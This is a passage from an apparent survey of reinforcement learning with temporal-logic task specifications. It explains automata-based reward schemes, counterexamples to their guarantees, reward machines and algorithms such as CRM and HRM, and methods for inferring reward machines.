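A policy that depends only on the current pair is memoryless in the product but has memory in the original environment. Nobody needs to build the product in advance, because a program can run alongside the agent and update the automaton's state after every step.

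The construction multiplies the number of environment states by the number of automaton states. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) tested it on a road network with 320 states and an automaton with 37, so the product had 11,840. To partly offset this growth, their algorithm uses each observed move to update its estimates of the transition probabilities for every pair with the same environment state. This works because the automaton doesn't affect how the environment behaves.

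### Visiting A and B for ever

For the coffee errand, a single reward on completion is enough. Sadigh and colleagues also gave an agent a task that is never complete, which was to visit regions A and B of a grid again and again and never enter region C:

G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬C

The agent needs a reward for alternating between A and B, because rewarding each step in A or B would let it stay in A and collect the reward forever. A Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces, can provide this reward. Hahn and colleagues mark transitions as accepting instead of states, so three states are enough here.

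| Current state | Label read | Next state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | A | Waiting for B | No |
| Waiting for A | neither A nor C | Waiting for A | No |
| Waiting for B | B | Waiting for A | Yes |
| Waiting for B | neither B nor C | Waiting for B | No |
| Either of these | C | Failed | No |
| Failed | anything | Failed | No |

The automaton takes one accepting transition per round, so an agent that keeps visiting both regions gets infinitely many, while an agent that stays in A gets no more.

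This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each label leads to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as F G green ("eventually green for ever"). If one could express this formula, it would have to make an accepting transition after enough green labels in a row. Inserting one label without green and then continuing with green would eventually produce another accepting transition. Repeating this forever gives a contradiction, because the automaton accepts the resulting trace by making infinitely many accepting transitions, but the trace violates the formula by leaving green infinitely often.

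### A jump that the agent has to choose

A Büchi automaton can handle F G green if it may guess the moment from which only green will follow. Unrestricted guessing is as unsuitable here as it was in reactive synthesis. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts guessing by dividing its states into two parts. The run starts in the first part, which contains no accepting transitions, and may jump to the second, which is deterministic and contains all the accepting transitions. After the jump, the run cannot return to the first part. These automata can express every LTL formula.

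Take the instruction "eventually red, or eventually green for ever", written F red ∨ F G green.

| Current state | Label read | Next state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | red | Red seen | No |
| Undecided | anything else | Undecided | No |
| Undecided | none (jump) | Committed to green | No |
| Red seen | anything | Red seen | Yes |
| Committed to green | green | Committed to green | Yes |
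| Committed to green | anything else | Failed | No |
| Failed | anything | Failed | No |

Because no event in the environment triggers the jump, Bozkurt and colleagues add it to the agent's list of actions. When the agent chooses it, the automaton's state changes but the robot stays where it is. An agent on a green patch where it can remain should jump, because staying there earns nothing before it jumps. An agent that sometimes slips off the patch should look for a red square instead. If it jumps too early, it cannot undo the jump during that episode, but it can choose differently in the next one.

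The automaton can also reject a run that satisfies the formula. If an agent commits to green, slips off and later crosses a red square, it has done what the instruction asked, but its automaton is stuck in the failed state. An agent that stays on green forever without jumping also satisfies the instruction, but its run is not accepted. For a given policy, the probability of acceptance can therefore be lower than the probability of satisfaction. Hahn and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the maximum values of these two probabilities are equal for suitably constructed automata, so the best policy in the product is also the best policy for the formula.

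### Rewards from Rabin automata and how they fail

Sadigh and colleagues avoided guessing by using a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is more flexible. The condition is a list of pairs of sets, (G₁, B₁), (G₂, B₂) and so on. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set G infinitely often and the bad set B only finitely often. For F G green, one pair is enough, with green steps in G and all other steps in B.

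They turned each pair into a reward function, with a positive reward in G, a penalty in B and zero elsewhere. The agent learns one policy per pair, and a program then checks which policies satisfy the formula. Their theorem states that this procedure finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 if one exists, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

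Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The action "rest" keeps it where it is, and "go" moves it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. It must settle permanently in a cell marked g₀ or in one marked g₁, and never enter a cell marked b. The start's two neighbours are marked g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is marked b. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But the automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁, and each reward function uses only one of them. Under the reward for g₀, an agent that lands on g₁ earns nothing by resting, so it moves again and may land on b. If both directions are equally likely, the best policy under either reward satisfies the formula with a probability of only 2/3.

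Their other counterexample has a single pair and an empty bad set, and it affects any scheme that gives a fixed reward for each accepting transition. The formula requires infinitely many such transitions, however rare, but the agent gets more reward when they are frequent. Consider two policies for the mailroom duty. One is certain to visit the mailroom every ten steps for ever. The other has a 50% chance of being there at every step and otherwise never gets there. With a reward of 1 per visit and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted return is 10.5 for the reliable policy and 50 for the risky one. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 does not help, because the risky policy also has the higher average reward per step.

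Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening introduced the first reward based on limit-deterministic automata in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018). These automata have no pairs, so the agent does not have to commit to one in advance. In *Getting to school on time* (2021), a thesis that compares these methods, Braun lists the scheme as one that finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 if such a policy exists. Bozkurt and colleagues dispute this and write that the algorithm may fail to converge to such a policy when the product contains regions where the automaton never accepts. Braun credits later papers by Hasanbeig and his co-authors with the stronger guarantee of maximising the probability of satisfaction. In one of them, a second, pessimistic learner estimates which actions are safe and restricts the agent to those while it explores.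 On a slippery grid and in Pacman, this reduced visits to unsafe states and the agent learned a good policy faster.

### Two ways to stop counting visits

Hahn and colleagues proposed a reward that the agent can collect only once. They add a final state, the sink, to the product. Every accepting transition leads to the sink with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the sink. If accepting transitions keep occurring forever, the agent eventually reaches the sink with probability 1, however rare those transitions are. In the mailroom example, the reliable policy now has a value of 1 and the gamble has a value of 0.5.

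A policy that passes through k accepting transitions and then stops accepting still reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 20, this undeserved credit is 18% at ζ = 0.99 and 0.2% at ζ = 0.9999. The main theorem is that above some threshold for ζ, every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof gives a sufficient condition,

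(1 − ζ) · f < d,

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before the agent settles into its final region, and d is the difference in success probability between the best policies and the next best. With f = 20 and d = 0.01, ζ has to be above 0.9995. Both numbers depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer does not know, so the theorem establishes that a good ζ exists without telling the designer how to choose it.

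If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but an experiment showed that the value matters in practice. In one test model, the agent chooses between two chains. One is full of accepting transitions but ends in a region without any, while the other has none but leads to a region where they recur forever. For low ζ, Q-learning could not distinguish the two choices and mixed them, so the policy succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, the success probability jumped to 1.

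Bozkurt and colleagues objected that Q-learning can get stuck at wrong values without discounting. In a loop without rewards, each table entry only has to equal the best entry that follows it. If all entries start at 1, they already meet this condition, so more experience won't lower them to the correct value of 0. A discount factor below 1 prevents this by shrinking the entries at every update.

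Their own scheme uses two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In every other state, it earns nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. A run in which every state is accepting is worth

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1.

Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. A run that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every ten steps then has a value of 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99999⁹), or about 0.99. Visiting the mailroom less often barely lowers the agent's return, so it again prefers the reliable policy to the gamble. The scheme is closely related to the sink, since 1 − γ_B is the expected reward when the run ends with that probability and yields a reward of 1 if it does.

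The value of a policy approaches its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0, meaning that γ approaches 1 much faster than γ_B. Above some threshold, the optimal policy also maximises the satisfaction probability. Here too, the threshold depends on the unknown environment.

### A short risky route and a long safe one

Discounting can change what the agent does even when the task is only to reach a goal. Suppose the agent can take a one-step route that reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck, or a 20-step route that always succeeds. It earns 1 on arrival. The formula F goal is satisfied no matter when the agent arrives, so the long route is better. With discount factor γ, the short route is worth 0.9 because its reward comes at the first step, while the long route is worth γ¹⁹ because its reward comes 19 steps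 later. The agent therefore prefers the short route when γ¹⁹ < 0.9.

With γ = 0.99, the long route is worth 0.83, so the agent takes the short one and fails one time in ten. With γ = 0.999, the long route is worth 0.98 and the agent takes it. The agent's choice changes at about γ = 0.9945, where γ¹⁹ = 0.9. If the safe route took 200 steps, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.9995. A designer who doesn't know the lengths and risks of the routes cannot tell whether a discount factor is high enough. From 2021, theorists proved that no general method can remove this kind of difficulty.

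Braun computed the same effect on a simulated frozen lake of five by five cells, where an agent has to reach a friend who has fallen through the ice. A safe path runs around the edge. Crossing the ice is shorter, but half of all moves there go in a random direction, and some cells are traps. Without discounting, the optimal policy follows the safe path. With γ = 0.9 the agent leaves the path after two steps, with 0.75 after one, and with 0.6 it walks onto the ice immediately.

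Without any discount, every cell of the safe path has the value 1, because the agent can still succeed from each of them. An agent that only looks for a cell with the highest value may then walk up and down the path forever without reaching the friend. Braun avoids this by giving every optimal action some probability, and Hahn and colleagues likewise let the agent choose at random among the actions it rates highest.

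People often do want speed, but a discount factor is a poor substitute for a deadline. In another of Braun's examples, the agent has three steps to reach the goal. At a junction, it can choose a safe action, which needs two steps and always works, or a risky one, which needs one step and works half the time. It should choose the safe action if it arrives with two steps left and the risky one if it arrives with one. A policy that looks only at the current state must do the same thing in both cases, whatever the discount factor. Braun solves this by learning a separate table entry for each number of steps remaining.

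### Changing the language of the instruction

Two proposals from 2017 changed the logic as well as the reward. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) introduced geometric LTL (GLTL), a task language designed to keep its meaning when the environment changes, which numerical rewards often do not. In GLTL, each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at each step. As Braun explains, "eventually b" then means that b must hold within k steps, where k is drawn from a geometric distribution. With an expiry probability of 0.01, an "always" must hold for about 100 steps on average. A program translates the formula into a small MDP with accepting and rejecting states, combines it with the environment, and gives the agent a reward of 1 for acceptance.

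Random expiry lets an agent learn an approximately optimal policy in finite time, which ordinary LTL does not allow in general. But it affects the two routes in the same way as discounting. If "eventually" remains in force after each further step with probability 0.99, the probability that it is still in force at the end of the long route is 0.83, so the agent again prefers the short one. The reward is now faithful to the formula because the formula itself includes a preference for speed. Any mismatch with what the person meant is now in the written instruction rather than the reward. Braun adds that Littman and colleagues do not explain how to choose expiry probabilities that guarantee how quickly the agent finishes.

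The other proposal addresses scarce rewards. An agent that earns 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise may go through thousands of episodes without learning anything. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards* (Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta, 2017) replaced true and false with a number called robustness, which measures how clearly a finite run satisfies or violates the formula. The basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the target is below 1 metre". An inequality's robustness is the margin by which it holds, and is negative if it fails. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" the largest.

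Suppose a robot must come within 1 metre of a target at some point and always stay more than 0.5 metres from an obstacle. A run that comes within 0.4 metres of the target and never closer than 0.7 metres to the obstacle has margins of 0.6 and 0.2, so its robustness is 0.2. If the robot stays clear of the obstacle but gets no closer than 3 metres to the target, the robustness is −2. If it gets within 2 metres, the robustness is −1. The agent can learn from failures because the second failure scores higher than the first. Braun reports that Li and colleagues got better results this way than with hand-written rewards based on distance, and that the method works with continuous states and actions.

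They gave no guarantee about the satisfaction probability, and a high average robustness does not ensure that this probability is high. For example, a policy whose runs always have robustness 0.1 always satisfies the formula. A second policy, whose runs have robustness 2 half the time and −1 the other half, violates the formula half the time. An agent that maximises expected robustness still chooses the second policy, because its average is 0.5.

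| Scheme | What the agent earns | Guarantee claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues, 2014 | A bonus in the good set and a penalty in the bad set of one Rabin pair | Probability 1 where possible; refuted by counterexample |
| Littman and colleagues, 2017 | 1 for satisfying a formula whose operators expire at random | Highest probability of satisfying the GLTL formula, not the original LTL one |
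| Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017 | The robustness of the run | None |
| Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018 | A reward for acceptance by a limit-deterministic automaton | Probability 1 where possible; disputed |
| Hahn and colleagues, 2018 | 1 for reaching a sink that accepting transitions sometimes lead to | Highest probability, for ζ above an unknown threshold |
| Bozkurt and colleagues, 2019 | 1 − γ_B in each accepting state, with two discount factors | Highest probability, for γ above an unknown threshold |

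### Small test worlds

Most of the experiments ran in simulations small enough for a program to compute the right answer. Hahn and colleagues used 21 models with between 3 and 122 states, and automata with at most 25. A verification program with full access to each model confirmed the probabilities the agent had learned. The best possible satisfaction probability was 1 in all but two models, so the tests provide less evidence about tasks where every policy sometimes fails.

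Bozkurt and colleagues tested two grids in which the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. In the first, it had to settle in a safe cell without crossing an unsafe one. The shortest way from one corner carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the robot learned a detour that avoided the risk. In the second, a nursery, the robot had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger after each visit, notify an adult if the baby woke up, and stay out of a danger zone. The formula has six clauses, its automaton has 47 states and the product has 940. Training on this small problem ran for up to 100 million steps (100,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each).

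Sadigh and colleagues came closest to a practical application with their simulated road network of two intersections. The traffic lights had to keep two roads from filling up permanently, repeatedly clear the queues on two others, and give pedestrians at least 45 seconds to cross. A controller computed from an approximate traffic model did not fully satisfy the formula, but after further learning on the simulated traffic, it often did. The refutation of the theorem does not invalidate this result, but it limits it to evidence about one network.

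In the overview *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Suguman Bansal (2022) concludes that methods which convert a specification into rewards generally learn good policies in finite environments, and for simple tasks in continuous ones. Bansal illustrates the limits with a nine-room building, where an agent must reach one of two corner regions and then a third region. The agent learned to go to the corner with no obstacle in the way, although there is no direct path from there to the third region. The policy was myopic, meaning that it pursued the current subgoal without regard to the next. Later algorithms split the specification into subtasks, learn a policy for each, and plan over the whole sequence.

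### Recent successors

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) keeps the product but gives the agent more information than a reward for acceptance. It extracts from each automaton state the subgoals that would advance the task and the conditions that would make it fail permanently. The agent observes the current subgoals as part of its state. When it misses one, the algorithm relabels the attempt as if the place it reached had been the subgoal, so failures also produce rewards. A second network learns to predict whether an action will lead to a violation at any later time, and the agent chooses the most rewarding action among those it predicts to be safe.

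The researchers compared the algorithm with two others on five tasks, using a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. On the two tasks without forbidden regions, one of the other algorithms, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal, did about as well. On the three tasks with forbidden regions, the new algorithm succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the robot and task, while neither of the others exceeded 15%. Without the relabelling, its average success rate over the four finite tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%, which suggests that scarce rewards had been a major obstacle. The researchers also used the method to train a policy for a robot arm reaching into a storage cabinet. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on a real arm.

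One of the five tasks was an endless patrol, which no finite test can confirm. Manganaris and colleagues counted a run as successful if the robot completed at least one full round within 1,000 steps and was never unsafe. They prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy only for finite state spaces, but their robots move in continuous ones. The algorithm requires deterministic Büchi automata, so it cannot handle the instruction "eventually green for ever".

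Other researchers have replaced the discounted return with the average reward per step, which does not favour early rewards over late ones. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies this idea to omega-regular objectives, a class of conditions on endless traces that includes all LTL formulas. If the agent receives a fixed reward for every accepting transition, the policy with the highest average may still be one that fails half the time, as in the mailroom gamble. The reward therefore has to take some other form.

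## 2018 to 2026: reward machines, which give the agent a memory of the task

In most reinforcement learning, the agent receives each reward as a number and never sees the program that computed it. It has to find out by trial and error what earns a reward, although a person wrote the program and could have shown it to the agent. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith proposed a format for showing it, called a reward machine. A reward machine is an automaton that takes events as input and outputs rewards that depend on its state. *Reward Machines*, their longer account of the idea, presents several algorithms that use the automaton to learn from fewer steps in the environment.

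### A machine for the corridor errand

A simple reward machine consists of

- U, a finite set of states;
- u₀, the state in which it starts;
- F, a set of terminal states, which is empty for tasks that never end;
- δᵤ, a transition function that takes the current state and the events of the latest step and gives the next state;
- δᵣ, a reward function that takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

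The labelling function supplies the events. A reward machine with two states plus a terminal state is enough for the corridor errand, in which the agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀, no coffee yet | none | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀, no coffee yet | office | end | 0 |
| u₁, coffee fetched | office | end | 1 |
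| u₁, coffee fetched | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The agent learns over pairs of a cell and a machine state, as in the product construction. In the general version of the definition, δᵣ gives each machine state a complete Markov reward function instead of a number. This lets a designer also penalize a robot for the force it applies to its joints, which a short list of events would not capture. A general machine with a single state is an ordinary Markov reward function.

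### Two lessons from every step

Suppose the agent walks into the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on the pairs learns only that this step earned no reward. An agent that has the table can also work out that the same step would have earned 1 if the machine had been in u₁. The algorithm counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) does this systematically.

1. The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′.
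2. The labelling function reports the events of that step.
3. For every machine state, the program looks up the next machine state and the reward that these events would have produced.
4. Q-learning updates one entry for each machine state, as if the agent had taken the step in all of them.

The corridor's machine has two non-terminal states, so each real step gives two updates. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a table that starts at zero, the failed walk raises the value of going right from M with coffee to 0.5. If the agent goes left in its next episode, fetches the coffee and returns to M, it already prefers going right, toward the office. Without the extra update, both directions would still have the value 0 and the agent would choose at random.

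The steps CRM invents are accurate samples, for the same reason that Sadigh and colleagues could share their estimates between automaton states. Tabular Q-learning with CRM therefore still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of environment state and reward-machine state. Some updates are wasted on combinations that never occur, such as standing at the coffee machine without having fetched coffee.

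The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea but keeps a separate table for each machine state. QRM and CRM behave identically with tables, but with neural networks QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. This makes CRM much easier to program.

QRM grew out of an earlier algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues, which used progression to find the subtasks of an instruction. In that algorithm, the agent learns a separate set of Q-values for each instruction and each subtask. The instructions "b, then c" and "d, then c" both leave the subtask "eventually c" once the first part is done, so the agent learns three sets of Q-values. It updates all three at every step.

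### Shaping that leaves the optimum alone

Another use of the machine is to reward progress without making an endless loop the best plan, as some payments did in the corridor. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe form of payment in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Step 0 adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and step 1 adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which cancels the term γΦ(s₁). If terminal states have potential 0, later terms cancel in the same way until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The total reward changes by the same amount for every plan from the same start, so the ranking of those plans doesn't change.

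Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically in *LTL and Beyond* (2019). They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the next event, calculate the value of each machine state, and use the negative of that value as the potential. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, u₀ has value 0.9 and u₁ has value 1, so the potentials are −0.9 and −1. The steps of the intended trip now earn rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2.

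| Plan | Return before shaping | Return after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Intended trip | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| Direct walk to the office | 0 | 0.9 |
| Endless loop to the coffee machine | 0 | 0.9 |

Some of the shaped rewards look wrong in isolation. An agent that enters the office without coffee immediately earns 0.9 for failing. Its total is no higher than that of an agent that goes back and forth forever, and lower than that of an agent that delivers the coffee. The designer cannot cancel this reward by giving failure a different potential from success, because the amount left over at the end of a run would then depend on where the run ended, and the optimal policy could change.

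The guarantee covers only extra rewards of this form. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, point out that two common exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for seeing something new, lack it. Their experiments also illustrate that preserving the best policy may do little to help an agent learn it. In one test, agents had to discover an invisible path through a grid by probing. A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path left the best policy unchanged, but the success rates of five networks with memory all fell from between 14% and 20% to zero. Adding one of the exploration bonuses raised them to between 17% and 58%.

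### One policy for each transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) divides the task at the machine's transitions. For each transition, the agent learns a policy, called an option, that tries to trigger it as quickly as possible. A higher-level policy chooses a new option whenever the machine changes state. If the task is to deliver coffee and mail, the higher-level policy can learn to start with whichever is closer. Each option is trained with a bonus reward every time it succeeds, so rewards are more frequent. Each step the agent takes in the environment trains all the options.

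HRM can miss the optimal policy because each option is trained to finish its own part of the task without regard to what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is two steps from the agent and ten from the office, and another is four steps from the agent and three from the office. The option for fetching coffee goes to the nearer machine, where it earns its bonus sooner, so the errand takes 12 steps instead of 7. The higher-level policy cannot correct this, because both machines trigger the same transition and it has only one option for that transition.

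| Algorithm | Updates per real step | Keeps the optimal policy (with tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the pairs | One | Yes |
| QRM and CRM | One per machine state | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | As in the algorithm it modifies | Yes, with Q-learning or CRM |
| HRM | One per option | Not always |

When a neural network replaces the table, none of these algorithms has a guarantee of convergence.

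### Grids, moving balls and a simulated cheetah

The researchers compared the algorithms in several simulations, with plain learning on the pairs as the baseline.

| Domain | Tasks and runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld | Four tasks learned together, 60 runs | CRM soon solved all four optimally; HRM was faster at first but ended below the optimum |
| Craft grid | Ten tasks such as making a bridge from wood and iron, 60 runs on ten maps | The same pattern, with a wider gap to plain Q-learning |
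| Box of moving balls | Ten tasks such as touching a red ball and then a green one, 20 runs on ten maps | CRM ended best; HRM was faster at first |
| Cheetah robot, laps | Running back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, 20 runs | About nine laps with CRM and six with HRM |
| Cheetah robot, one way | Reaching a distant point, 20 runs | Under 90 steps with HRM; CRM managed 120 in some runs but was unreliable |

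CRM suits the cheetah task of running laps, while HRM suits the one-way task. On the laps, the HRM robot ran at full speed until it reached the turning point and overshot it, while the CRM robot learned to brake beforehand. CRM also learns from accidents there, because a robot that reaches one end while heading for the other learns what reaching that end would have earned on the way back. On the one-way task, only arrival at the last point earns the large reward, so CRM's invented steps contain no more successes than the real ones. HRM works well there because it earns a bonus at every intermediate point and running at full speed is close to optimal. The baseline did no better than random on the laps even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

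These methods reduce the number of steps the agent needs, but each step takes more computation. Training on the ten craft tasks together took 1.3 minutes with plain Q-learning, 49 minutes with CRM and 62 minutes with HRM. With neural networks and a single task, the difference was small, partly because a graphics processor can do many updates in parallel. The size of HRM's shortfall depends on the measure. If the best policy needs 100 steps and HRM's needs 104, HRM gets 96% of the optimal reward per step but only 66% of the optimal discounted return at γ = 0.9.

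Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in both grids but made HRM worse. In the box of balls, it made every algorithm worse when the tasks were learned together. Camacho and colleagues ran QRM 30 times in each of the same three domains and found a clear benefit in the grids but none in the box of balls. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimum, but neither paper explains why a neural network has more trouble reaching it.

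### Formulas for runs that end

A person who prefers formulas can write the task in logic and have a program build the machine. LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi studied in 2013, is convenient for this. It has the same syntax as LTL, but its traces have a last step, which changes what some formulas mean. X φ is false at the last step because nothing follows. G ¬lab covers only the steps up to the end, so a program can confirm it once the run is over. G F mailroom requires a visit at or after every step, including the last, so a finite trace satisfies it exactly when the robot ends up in the mailroom, whereas in ordinary LTL the robot must be there infinitely often.

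Camacho and colleagues start from a list of formulas φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each with a reward, and build the machine in two stages.

1. A program translates each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state at the end.
2. The program runs all the automata side by side. Each state of the reward machine is a list with one state from every automaton. After each step, the machine pays the rewards of all formulas whose automata have just entered or remained in an accepting state.

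In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although existing tools work well in practice. Combining automata multiplies their sizes, so automata with 4, 5 and 6 states give a machine with up to 120 states.

Because the machine gives a reward whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula, a formula that states the instruction correctly can still produce the wrong reward. F(coffee ∧ F office) remains true after the delivery, so the robot would earn the reward again at every later step. Camacho and colleagues therefore add a clause that allows the robot, once it has the coffee, to be in the office only at the final step. This clause is needed only because of how the machine assigns rewards, so the person giving the instruction has no reason to think of it.

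LTLf cannot describe everything that a finite automaton can track. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a robot has visited the mailroom an even number of times, but no LTLf formula can. De Giacomo and Vardi's linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) can describe everything a finite automaton can track, but its syntax is less intuitive. Camacho and colleagues also list regular expressions and parts of several programming and specification languages as starting points. They want one learning algorithm to work for all of these languages, since each translates into the same kind of machine.

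### Rules from a separate authority

An agent's instructions may come from more than one party. De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi addressed this case in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019), named after a science-fiction device that keeps robots obedient. The agent already has its own reward and sensors. A separate authority, such as a building manager, writes rules in LTLf or LDLf about propositions that the authority's own sensors detect, and attaches a reward to each rule. The agent does not need to know what these propositions mean. It receives the current state of each rule's automaton as an extra input, adds the authority's rewards to its own, and learns as usual.

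The restraining bolt influences the agent only through rewards and does not block any action, so the agent will break a rule if doing so yields more discounted reward. Suppose a delivery yields a reward of 10, takes five steps through a forbidden lab or ten steps around it, and the discount factor is 0.9. Before any penalty, the detour is worth 3.87 and the shortcut 6.56. A penalty of 2 on the third step lowers the shortcut to 4.94, and the agent still goes through the lab. A penalty of 5 lowers it to 2.51, and the agent takes the detour. To set a large enough penalty, the authority has to know roughly how much the agent gains by breaking the rule.

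### What a finite machine cannot count

A reward machine can distinguish histories only as far as a finite automaton can, meaning that the histories must form regular languages. It can represent sequences, choices, loops and prohibitions, but it cannot count without limit. Suppose a robot should deliver exactly as many cups as people have requested, with no upper limit. There are eleven possible counts from 0 to 10 requests, so a machine with ten states must be in the same state for at least two of them. It then rewards the same deliveries in both cases, so in one of them it rewards the wrong number of cups. If there are never more than nine outstanding requests, ten states are enough.

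This limit is less strict in real training, where episodes have a maximum length. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with a maximum length, a finite machine can reproduce any reward that takes finitely many values and approximate any bounded reward as closely as desired. The proof uses a machine with a separate state for every step of every possible run. Even with only two possible labels per step, 20 steps allow more than a million label sequences, so the machine in the proof would be far too large to help an agent learn.

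### Learning the machine from rewards

All the algorithms above assume that somebody has supplied the reward machine. In joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), a method from 2020, the agent finds the machine itself. It still receives rewards from the environment and labels from a labelling function, and it looks for a machine that explains the rewards.

1. The agent starts with a one-state machine that always pays 0, and explores.
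2. One day it happens to complete the errand. The labels were {coffee}, { }, {office} and the rewards 0, 0, 1, which contradicts the machine. The agent stores the trace.
3. A solver looks for the smallest machine that agrees with all stored traces. One state is enough if the machine pays 1 for the office.
4. The agent now walks straight to the office and earns 0, which is another contradiction. No one-state machine can pay both 1 and 0 for the same event, so the solver turns to two states.

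One of the two-state machines that fit both traces is the intended one, which changes state when it reads "coffee". Another changes state when it reads an empty label, which amounts to "spend a step somewhere empty before going to the office". Both give the same rewards in the corridor, because the agent only reads an empty label when it comes back from the coffee machine. The agent can therefore learn an optimal policy with either. In a larger building with other empty cells, the mistaken machine would reward the wrong behaviour. A machine learned this way fits the rewards the agent can encounter in training, but it may differ from the instruction everywhere else.

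JIRP learns from whatever traces exploration produces, whereas Xu and colleagues have the agent ask questions using L*, a classic algorithm for learning automata from a teacher. In a membership query, the agent asks what reward a particular sequence of labels earns, and in an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed machine is correct. There is no teacher, so the agent answers the questions itself by trying to produce the sequence in the environment. It learns one set of Q-values for answering queries and another for the task. In OfficeWorld and a Minecraft-like grid, this method converged to an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than JIRP and two other algorithms, and in its most favourable cases the others did not converge at all. Convergence is guaranteed only if episodes are longer than a certain minimum.

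Both methods spare the designer from describing the reward to the agent. But they need an environment that already gives the right rewards at the right times, so someone must still first turn the instruction into a reward.

### Learning from an expert's movements

*Reward Machines* named learning the machine and the labelling function together as an open problem. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, solve a version of it using only the behaviour of an expert who is already carrying out the task, without observing rewards, labels or machine states. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the corridor, if the expert goes left from M at the start but goes right from M after visiting C, something about the visit must have changed the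 machine state. A solver then searches for a labelling of the cells and a transition function under which the two histories in every such pair lead to different machine states.

They prove that histories longer than |S| · u² add no further constraint, where |S| is the number of cells and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a grid of 16 cells and a machine of up to four states, this is 256 steps, but nine were enough in their experiments. In one experiment, a robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order. The solver found 36 solutions, all of them the correct machine and labelling with different names for the states and labels.

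Checking every history up to length nine produced about 414 million conflicting pairs, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. The researchers therefore let the program choose which histories to ask about. It looks for a pair of histories to which about half of the remaining candidate machines assign the same state. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, those candidates are eliminated. This reduced the number of pairs to 292,000 and halved the running time. In the better of two settings, 96.6% of trials arrived at the correct set of solutions by length 13, whereas with randomly chosen pairs an average of 378 candidates remained.

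The assumptions are strong. The program must be given the transition probabilities and the probability that the expert takes each action after any history, and the expert must be optimal in a particular sense that includes some randomness. A real observer would have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues rely on earlier methods for the further step of finding the rewards. They describe their work as a foundation and not yet a practical tool.

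### Machines that read the state directly

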